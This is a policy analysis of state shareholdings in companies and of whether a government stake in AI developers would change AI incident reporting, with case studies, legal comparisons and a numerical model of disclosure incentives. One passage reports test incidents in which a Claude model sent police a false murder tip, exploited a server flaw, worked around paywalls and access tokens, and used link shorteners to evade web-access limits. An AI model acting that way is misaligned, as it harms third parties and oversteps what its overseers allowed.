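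Reporting also gave Airbus a chance at a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges and eventually drop them if the company pays and reforms. A conviction could have shut Airbus out of public contracts in many countries, and the company estimated the revenue at risk at more than €200 billion in the worst case. New managers also made cooperation easier. Airbus replaced its chief executive and parted with 63 senior managers, and it gave investigators access to more than 30 million documents.

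UKEF's role fits the evidence from banking, where American investigators scrutinised Colonial Bank when it applied for rescue money. An agency that is about to risk public money has a reason to ask questions, and it can refuse to pay if the answers are unsatisfactory. Britain owned no shares in Airbus. Three states did, but the judgment doesn't credit any of them with raising the alarm.

France protected some information but didn't protect Airbus from a penalty. Its authorities controlled which documents reached the SFO and treated the values of individual contracts as too sensitive to publish. But French prosecutors ran their own investigation, and France received about €2.1 billion of the settlement, according to the BBC's *Airbus to pay SFO €1bn in corruption settlement*. As an 11 percent shareholder, the French state bore roughly €400 million of the total cost, so it gained more from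 the fine than it lost as an owner, as Lower Saxony did with Volkswagen.

The comparison with BAE is limited because most of the bribes in the British case against Airbus concerned civilian airliners, nobody threatened to stop sharing intelligence about terrorists, and Britain had no deferred prosecution agreements until 2014, after the BAE case. But if a large state shareholding were enough to stop a corruption inquiry, it would probably have stopped this one. The judge wrote that "No company is too big to prosecute", although the possible damage to employees and suppliers was one of the reasons Airbus was spared a trial.

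### The Pentagon as shareholder, buyer and inspector

The US Department of Defense has begun to combine roles that were mostly separate in the European cases. It owns part of MP Materials and must buy all of the company's magnets for ten years, according to CFR's *How the Government Invests*. L3Harris (2026) announced in April that the department had also invested $1 billion in Missile Solutions, L3Harris's rocket motor business. The department gets warrants, as well as preferred shares that turn into ordinary shares when the business floats on the stock market, which L3Harris planned for the second half of the year. L3Harris keeps 80 percent, according to Washington Technology's *DOD completes $1B investment in L3Harris missile solutions unit* (2026).

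L3Harris's rocket-motor business makes motors for missiles such as the Tomahawk, so the Pentagon depends on it whether or not it owns any shares. The Pentagon's investment seems unlikely to give it much more information. According to Defense One's *Pentagon to invest $1B in L3Harris rocket-motor spinoff* (2026), L3Harris's chief executive told investors that the department had no board seats and no influence over management. The Pentagon will learn about faulty motors mainly through its contracts and the inspectors it sends to suppliers' factories.

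Suppose one of those inspectors finds cracks in the fuel of a batch of motors, and stopping production would cost the company $50 million. If the department held 10 percent of the shares, it would lose $5 million through them, which is trivial for the department and far less important than whether the missiles work. A shortage of missiles would put much more pressure on the inspector to approve the batch than that loss would, and it would also do so at a wholly private supplier.

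A failed investment may hurt the officials who chose it more than it hurts the budget. CSIS notes that Republicans used the collapse of Solyndra, a company with a government loan guarantee, to attack the Obama administration. That political damage also arose without a shareholding, but a minister or official who announces a stake in a missile maker gives opponents similar grounds for attack.

Some conflicts do come from the shares themselves. The flotation turns the department's investment into shares it can sell, so the department has an interest in a good price just when buyers most need to know about defects. If the defects are classified, the department will know about them but most other investors won't. The department also judges bids from L3Harris's competitors. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha, asked how conflicts of interest would be avoided and why the money had not gone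 to other companies, including Northrop Grumman. L3Harris's chief executive replied that the competition would be fair.

On this evidence, the state's role as customer explains more of the secrecy than its role as shareholder. The rules on classified information apply to a weapon whoever owns the contractor, Airbus warned A400M operators that owned none of its shares, and the inquiry into BAE ended even though the state held no ordinary shares in the company. In the BAE case, however, the government was also promoting an export and protecting an alliance. State shareholding matters more to what other investors are told, and perhaps to how readily officials classify bad news.

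L3Harris could eventually provide a better test. Northrop Grumman also makes solid rocket motors for the American military, so a researcher could compare the two companies' defect reports before and after the Pentagon's investment. The Pentagon would have to release the records first.

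## Proposals for government stakes in AI developers

By early December 2026, no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) had announced that it was giving or selling shares to the US government. OpenAI has offered a stake, President Trump likes the idea, and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would take half of every large AI company. The government has bought into dozens of businesses in other industries, which provides some evidence of how it behaves as a shareholder.

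### A portfolio with no ledger

The government held stakes in 41 companies at the start of December, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In July, when CFR had counted thirty deals, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the government kept no consolidated record of its holdings. Of the four agencies that held stakes, only the Development Finance Corporation had clear legal authority to own shares, under a law Congress wrote for development projects abroad. Some stakes rested on signed agreements, but others, including nine quantum computing deals the Commerce Department announced in a single week, looked more like outlines of terms.

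Unlisted companies in which the government holds stakes, such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, make no public securities filings. Federal budget rules treat a share purchase as money spent and barely record what it later earns, so the rise in the Intel stake from $8.9 billion to $42 billion appeared in no budget document. A fall presumably wouldn't either. An official who feared bad news from Intel would worry more about a success story going wrong than about a budget shortfall.

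The 2008 bank rescues had a special inspector general, but the government's stakes in 41 companies have no equivalent. In the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby mention a House bill that would give the existing stakes a legal framework after the fact, and a lawsuit arguing that Congress must authorise the government to own part of a listed company. For now, if one of these companies told its government shareholder about a dangerous fault, outsiders might struggle to work out which agency to ask.

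### Intel's passive shareholder

The stake in Intel is the best documented of these deals and the obvious model for a stake in an AI developer. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each with money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. It received about two-thirds of the shares when the deal closed, and the rest are held in escrow until Intel meets milestones in a Pentagon chip programme. The government also gave up contractual rights to reclaim money or share in profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant, and its new shares carry no board seat or special information rights.

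On paper, the government is a very passive shareholder in Intel. It has promised to vote with the board on most matters, which strengthens Intel's managers because they can enter most disputes with other investors knowing that about a tenth of the votes are on their side.

Intel's directors don't seem to have considered the government docile when they approved its stake in the company. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board materials disclosed in a shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The officer was also told that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. The full meeting notes remain under seal at Intel's request.

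These materials are Intel's record of what a government lawyer said, and Intel, which faces a lawsuit over the deal, benefits from evidence that it had little choice. But President Trump gave a similar account at the time. He said Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had walked in "wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion, according to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*.

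The government then apparently helped Intel find customers. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. None of this required a shareholder's vote. A commerce secretary could make the same calls for a company the state had no stake in, but he has more reason to when his department is the largest shareholder and the president regularly boasts about the share price.

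In the model from earlier in the report, an arrangement like this could make bad news more politically damaging without making faults more likely to be discovered. Intel's managers would rather not embarrass the government, a powerful shareholder with no contractual right to hear about a fault before anyone else. This combination is worse for disclosure than having no state shareholder. There is no evidence that Intel has hidden a fault for this reason, however, and as a listed company it must still tell investors any news that would move the share price.

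President Trump may also have a personal financial interest. According to Roytburg, accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. The White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

### Influence at Nvidia without any shares

The US government could next seek a stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier developers use. On 24 November Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about asking for a stake and that it was "probably not too late" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). A week later senior White House officials told Semafor that people should take the comments seriously. Trump had not yet proposed a stake to Nvidia, and nobody had disclosed a size, price or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government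 Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026).

The government had leverage over Intel because it could withhold grants. Primack thinks Trump has a different kind of leverage over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and has already shown that he can bully the company's board. CBS News reported that Trump had pushed for Huang's reinstatement while owning millions of dollars of Nvidia shares himself. If a president can already influence who runs a company without a government stake, a passive one would give him little extra control. But it would give the government a financial interest in AI developers buying more chips, and so in avoiding anything that might make them stop.

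### Five percent or fifty

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025. In April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper, which it introduced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The proposal for a 5 percent stake became public in July. Every leading American developer would contribute the same share of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to the Financial Times' account as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The company would donate the shares rather than sell them, according to The Next Web (2026).

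Trump's proposal is vaguer. In June, he described "a partnership with the American public" to reporters but gave no percentage. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund.

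Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make the transfer compulsory for companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics.

| | Size | Votes | Holder | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, for comparison | 9.9 percent | With the board on most matters | Commerce Department | New shares, paid for with public money |
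| OpenAI's proposal | 5 percent of each leading developer | Not specified | A public wealth fund | Donation |
| Trump's remarks | Not specified | Not specified | Undecided: children's accounts or a state fund | Voluntary deals |
| Sanders's bill | 50 percent | Full votes, and as many directors as they can elect | A fund run by an independent commission | Compulsory issue of new shares |

Who holds the stake could affect disclosure as much as the size of the stake does. A state fund with 5 percent could ask a developer difficult questions about safety failures. If the same shares were divided among millions of children's accounts, no single owner would have much reason to ask, unless someone voted all the shares together. The government might then own no shares itself, but a president could still have political reasons to dislike bad news from the company, because families with accounts would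 notice when the shares fell.

### How the Sanders bill would work

Under the bill, a developer with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Existing investors would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The government would receive the same proportion of every class of share, which would prevent founders from keeping control through a special class with extra votes. With exactly half the votes, the government could block an ordinary resolution but could not pass one alone.

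A commission of seven would cast those votes and choose the fund's directors. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from the same party, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The directors would have a duty to promote goals including public safety and worker welfare, even when that conflicted with the company's financial interests. This duty is unusual and could help disclosure. An ordinary director who pressed a company to reveal an expensive failure might worry that other shareholders would sue, but the bill would protect the fund's directors from such suits.

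The bill does much less to ensure that the public learns what those directors learn. The commission would publish its votes every quarter and a report on positions taken in boardrooms every year, but the report would leave out material information that the company had not made public. If a director learned of a failure serious enough to move the share price, the report couldn't mention it until the company had disclosed it. The bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. The report covers commissioners who sit on AI companies' boards, but elsewhere the bill forbids commissioners to sit on them, so as written the report would cover nobody.

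The bill also does not require companies to report safety failures. Its new reporting duty for businesses covers large purchases of AI services and equipment, which buyers would declare for tax purposes. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

### Shared gains and a public voice

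Supporters want a government stake in order to share AI profits with the public or to give the public some control over AI. Altman and Trump mostly talk about sharing the profits. Trump said that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. Sanders also wants to share the money, and his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a $7 trillion fund could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year. But he also wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down", a power that a 5 percent shareholder without a board seat would not have.

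Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund and its yearly payments would still shrink. A government that wants to slow a company down for safety's sake may find that its voters have come to rely on those payments.

Some critics doubt that the dividend would be large. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expected AI companies to pay no normal dividends for a very long time. The Sanders bill would have Congress draw up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year, without requiring the fund to sell any shares. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, that would be up to $350 billion a year, and it's not clear where that much cash would come from.

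Other critics object to mixing government and business. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. Sacks conceded that public ownership appealed even to conservatives, and blamed AI executives for advertising the technology's dangers without explaining its benefits (Fortune, 2026).

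American Action Forum's *AI* sets out the free-market case in more detail. Companies could use their government links to win regulations that keep out new competitors, and customers might choose an AI tool for its political connections rather than its quality. The think tank is particularly worried about one owner having directors at every large developer. American law forbids the same person to serve on the boards of two competitors, but here different people would represent the same government. The Sanders bill does prohibit the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors. The Forum also points out that even OpenAI's voluntary version would need Congress to create a fund and authorise an agency to hold the shares.

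Investors who spoke to Axios for *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the offer a public relations stunt and a political move to gain favour. The timing gave them some grounds for suspicion, because the government had just asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and had spent most of June restricting two of Anthropic's models under export controls. Lutnick was involved in both decisions and in the talks about stakes.

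Axios also notes that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The roles of shareholder and regulator do conflict, but at 5 percent the financial part of the conflict is easy to exaggerate. The federal government already takes 21 percent of American companies' taxable profits, a larger claim than a 5 percent shareholder has. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post, observes that governments tax cigarettes and still control them tightly. One important difference is that shares in a developer that makes losses, and so pays no tax on profits, can still rise or fall by billions of dollars on a single piece of news.

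Most other companies have shown little enthusiasm but have not refused outright. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were cool towards the idea in June, and Huang said he had not discussed it with the White House. By early July, none of Google, Meta or Anthropic had indicated that it would contribute shares, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic had proposed something related in its policy framework, which mentioned sovereign wealth funds and investment accounts for the public, with priority for people whose jobs were exposed to AI.

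### Governments that already own shares in AI companies

Foreign governments have been quicker to invest in American AI developers than the American government has. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, joined funding rounds at OpenAI and xAI in 2024. Qatar's state fund invested in xAI in December 2024 and in Anthropic in September 2025. GIC, a Singaporean state investor, also joined that Anthropic round and co-led the next one in February 2026.

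Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered the risk of influence before the company took Qatar's money. In a memo to staff that WIRED obtained in July 2025, he wrote that he wanted any Gulf investment to be purely financial, but worried that the hope of more money in later rounds would give the investors soft power. His concern applies to any company that needs cash and has a rich shareholder, whether or not that shareholder is a state. It also suggests that a foreign fund with a stake of a few percent could influence managers more than its votes imply, at least while they expect to need its money again.

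The French public investment bank Bpifrance has backed Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, since 2023. That autumn the French government opposed binding European rules for the largest AI models, as did Mistral. Germany and Italy took the same position, though neither government owned any of Mistral. All three governments wanted a European AI industry, which explains their position well enough without France's stake.

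China's arrangement is closer to a golden share. In 2021 an investor linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A similar fund took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both groups are now leading AI developers, though the state bought these stakes mainly to influence news and video. A director with close ties to the regulator can presumably report safety failures to it quickly, but the public may not hear about them, because the regulator's main job is to control what the public sees.

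Nobody appears to have compared safety disclosures by AI developers with and without state investors, or by the same developer before and after a state fund bought in. The comparison would be difficult even with good records, because the same few funds have invested in several of the leading American companies. That leaves hardly any large developers to serve as controls, apart from divisions of companies such as Google that don't need the money.

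### Would lenders see a promise of rescue?

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make it cheaper to borrow for data centres and chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, saying she had chosen the wrong word. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks, who was still at the White House, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed.

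It then emerged that OpenAI had written to the White House in October asking for more federal support for the industry. It asked the government to extend an existing tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and suggested loans and loan guarantees for companies that make equipment such as electrical transformers. Altman distinguished between helping the country build factories and guaranteeing OpenAI's own debts. The distinction is reasonable, although cheaper equipment would have helped OpenAI too.

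By then Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake for months. Mallaby interprets the 5 percent offer as a signal to investors that the government supports OpenAI and will make sure it gets contracts and stays in business. The idea surprised his co-host, Patterson, because she thought AI companies had plenty of access to capital. Lichtenberg called a public stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer" and cited a projected loss of $14 billion at OpenAI in 2026.

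A donated stake would not be a bailout, because OpenAI would receive no money for it. The stake would also give the government little reason to bail the company out later. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and no sensible government would take on commitments of that size to protect a $42.6 billion holding it had received for free. If the government did rescue OpenAI, it would probably be because banks and suppliers were about to fail with it or because the armed forces depended on its models, and both reasons would exist whether or not the government owned shares.

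The design of the fund also affects how much government help any one company could expect. If every leading developer contributed 5 percent and OpenAI alone collapsed, many of its customers would move to rivals that the fund also partly owned, so the government would have little financial reason to save OpenAI. It would have more reason to act if the whole industry were in trouble, which is also when lenders would most want help.

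The fund's purpose may matter more to lenders than the size of the stake. Investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were reassured by the companies' privileges and public mission even when the state owned no shares in them. A developer whose shares helped pay a yearly dividend to every American would also look somewhat like an instrument of public policy, and politicians would hesitate to let the payments stop.

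Sanders anticipated the problem with a clause headed "No bailout", which forbids the commission from using the fund's money to rescue an AI company. Congress could still pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget, and lenders who remember that the government rescued the mortgage agencies in 2008 despite their disclaimers might well expect it to. Comparing the interest rates on developers' bonds before and after a transfer of shares would show whether lenders expected a rescue.

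## What a government stake would change in AI incident reporting

A federal stake in an AI developer would matter most for failures that no law requires the company to report, because managers decide whether to disclose those, and a shareholder may be able to sway them. Many failures fall into this group, since the laws on AI incidents deal mainly with catastrophes.

### Who must report what

California's law took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains one must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

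- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law mostly has in mind single events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

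Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public doesn't see them, though the state may share them with the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary without company names. Until then, outsiders have no official count of reported incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar definitions but a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large, privately held developers must also tell the state who owns 5 percent or more of them. OpenAI's proposed donation of a 5 percent stake would exactly meet that threshold, so the company would probably have to formally notify New York's regulator of the federal stake.

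The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns models before their release and creates no duty to report incidents. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president refuses to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation" and offers developers a voluntary arrangement under which the government gets up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners do. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security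 Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials involved. His department holds the government's shares in Intel.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe, and some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or police and similar bodies in an emergency | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
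| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and police or similar bodies in an emergency | A yearly summary without names, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most others | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish reports | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
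| US order of June 2026 | None defined | None | Federal agencies, for voluntary review of models | No incident reports | None |

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year in May 2026. A penalty of three percent of that revenue would be about $1.4 billion, or 1,400 times California's maximum for one violation.

### What the laws leave to the company

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone. Under the EU code, the developer has five days to report the theft. California does not require a report, because the theft has not led to death or injury. Nor does it require one when a safety filter fails for a week before anyone exploits it, or when a model breaks into a website during a test without doing much damage. For models below the computing threshold, California only encourages companies to report.

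A sensible reason for keeping the definitions narrow is that developers run huge numbers of tests, and a small state office would struggle to find the serious results if it received a report on every odd one. But near misses are often the best warning of a later accident, and AI developers may leave many of them unreported, as the brake maker could with its sticking valve.

California's law partly fills the gap in other ways. Developers with revenue above $500 million must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who manage these risks if they warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger. If the federal government owned shares in the company, an employee who distrusted it could still go to the state attorney general.

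### A false tip in Philadelphia

These laws did not cover an incident on 18 July 2026. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms.

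The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which draws on local news reports. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and published its report two days later.

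The police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes this as a complaint about the time taken to report the incident, but Anthropic was unaware of the incident for most of that time. The company noticed what its model had done 72 days after the tip and called the police nine days later. Those nine days would have met California's deadline for a reportable incident but missed New York's.

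Neither state's rules would have applied anyway, because nobody died or was injured and the model wasn't deceiving Anthropic. Haiku is also one of the company's smaller models, so its training may not have reached the computing threshold.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each agency involved.

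The White House called the same events "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The White House also said that Anthropic did not tell the new Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force on advanced AI, about them until 9 October, the day the company published its report.

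Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing cases that no law required it to reveal, but it also had reason to think they might come out. The police had a record of the tip. Anthropic had also agreed to let the research group METR investigate after more serious incidents earlier in the year, when a misconfigured test gave Claude access to the open internet. METR could read transcripts from beyond the period of those incidents and question employees, who were free to share confidential information. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have published the October cases without that arrangement.

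The government responded sternly but with little legal backing. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force told AI companies to report and fix rogue behaviour immediately. A State Department spokesman said this was prompted by an Anthropic test model submitting visa applications. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Companies therefore know that officials want prompt reports, but not exactly what to report or what will happen if they don't.

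### The same decision with a 5 percent stake

The US government held no announced stake in Anthropic when the company made these disclosures. To show what a stake might change, the example below compares a hypothetical developer's incentives with and without a federal fund owning 5 percent of the company. The developer has found a similar incident in its logs, and no outsider knows about it. The numbers are illustrative, in millions of dollars, and are not estimates for Anthropic.

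Revealing the incident costs the developer 40 in lost customers and suspended tests (L). The political cost (P) is zero at first. No statute penalises silence about such an incident, so the penalties represent other actions officials can take, such as delaying the developer's next model or dropping it from a contract. The penalty is 10 if the developer reports the incident (s) and 110 if it hides the incident and officials find out (S). The chance of discovery (p) is 0.4.

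| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 50 | 60 | Report |
| Both penalties fall by 20 percent | 48 | 51 | Report |
| Both penalties fall by half | 45 | 38 | Hide |
| Political cost rises to 30 | 80 | 72 | Hide |
| Chance of discovery rises to 0.5 | 50 | 75 | Report |
| Chance of discovery falls to 0.3 | 50 | 45 | Hide |
| Loss falls to 20 | 30 | 52 | Report |

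The 20 percent cut in penalties matches the gap in clean air fines that Konisky and Teodoro found between public and private facilities. A 5 percent stake should produce less leniency than full public ownership, if it produces any, and in this example the company would hide the incident only if both penalties fell by at least about 29 percent. Even majority state ownership of TEPCO did not stop its regulator from keeping a plant idle for over two years. The evidence that penalties would fall by half is therefore weak.

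Political cost, P, is harder to measure, but a modest amount would be enough to make the company hide the incident, since the threshold is about 17. Intel's board materials show a government lawyer warning of consequences if the company refused a deal, so managers at a company with a federal shareholder have some reason to fear displeasing officials. The losses would also make headlines. If bad news cut OpenAI's March valuation by a tenth, a fund with a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion. But there is no evidence that Volkswagen's managers hid their software to protect Lower Saxony's ministers, and a failed cover-up might embarrass officials far more than an early report. If P were 30 after a report and 60 after a failed cover-up, hiding would cost 84 and the company would report the incident.

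The evidence on discovery is mixed. Chinese companies with state investors attracted more journalists and analysts, which supports the higher figure. Defence secrecy supports the lower figure, especially for a developer that sells to the armed forces, though that secrecy would come from the contracts, not the shares. A passive stake like the one in Intel might well change nothing, since Lower Saxony apparently got no warning from Volkswagen even with two board seats.

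The smaller loss represents an implicit government guarantee. Customers might stay with a developer that seemed to have government backing, as lenders stayed with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though a 5 percent stake probably wouldn't create that belief by itself. With a loss of 20, the company hides the incident only if weaker scrutiny lowers the probability of discovery below about 0.23.

Of these changes, an increase in the political damage from disclosure seems the most worrying, because a small increase changes the company's decision whether to disclose, and a passive government stake could cause one without making the failure more likely to be discovered. Any estimate of how likely a stake is to have this effect would be a guess.

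All of this begins when the company finds the incident, which took 72 of the 81 days in Philadelphia. A shareholder who wanted faster reports would have to worry more about how often anyone searched the logs than about dishonest managers. It would also have to avoid making discoveries so unwelcome that managers preferred not to search.

### Regulators with nothing invested

A federal stake gives California no financial reason to be lenient. If the state won the maximum penalty of $1 million, it would keep the full amount, while the federal fund would bear $50,000 of the loss through its shares. California already has other reasons to be lenient, because AI companies employ many of its taxpayers and its public pension funds may own some of their shares, but a federal stake wouldn't add to those reasons.

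California's fine is too small to give a company much reason to report. If the imaginary developer had a reportable incident and faced only that fine, with no trouble from federal officials, reporting would still cost 40 and hiding would cost about 16. The company would stay silent unless it thought discovery almost certain. A developer the size of Anthropic that expected the EU's maximum fine would report even if the chance of discovery were only 3 percent, although regulators rarely impose the maximum.

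European regulators have even less reason to protect an American government's investment. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, much as American regulators could keep Volkswagen's next cars off the market. But it may have more trouble learning about a failure during a test in San Francisco.

A government that owns a stake could still pressure other regulators. Britain's ministers intervened on behalf of BAE while the state held only a golden share, and the Trump administration has objected to European technology rules without owning any of the companies they affect. A stake worth tens of billions of dollars might make such objections more forceful. This pressure would at least come from outside the regulator, and European officials could resist it.

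### How the work could move to Washington

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, would end California's and New York's role in AI incident reporting. President Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws in December 2025, and Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats the June order as building on it. But an executive order can't repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a successful court case.

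In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covered laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block dangerous models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

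OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the June order, also proposes pre-emption. Congress would adopt the main elements of the state laws and then bar states from regulating the same risks. The plan is stronger than California's law in some respects. Companies would have to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights and dangerous behaviour by models, apparently even if nobody got hurt, and independent auditors would check large developers every year. But the reporting duty would cover incidents involving "deployed models", which could leave out a model still in testing.

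There are good arguments for a single national system. A company with an incident in progress would have one reporting deadline, and federal experts can see intelligence about weapons and hackers that a state emergency office can't. A federal power to block a model would also threaten a company much more than a $1 million fine. If no government owned shares in developers, the case for replacing the state laws with a strong federal one would be fairly persuasive.

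With a federal stake, the regulator and the shareholder would belong to the same government, and possibly to the same department. OpenAI proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, central to the new system. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and OpenAI suggests that CAISI's director report to the Commerce Secretary, who has taken part in the talks about stakes, or to another senior cabinet official. An official who judged that an OpenAI incident justified delaying a model could then be working for the cabinet member who had announced the investment.

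California's law also lets the state accept a federal law, or even a federal guidance document, in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard could then satisfy California by reporting only to the federal government. If the developer broke that standard, it would still violate California law, and the state could withdraw its approval if the standard became weaker.

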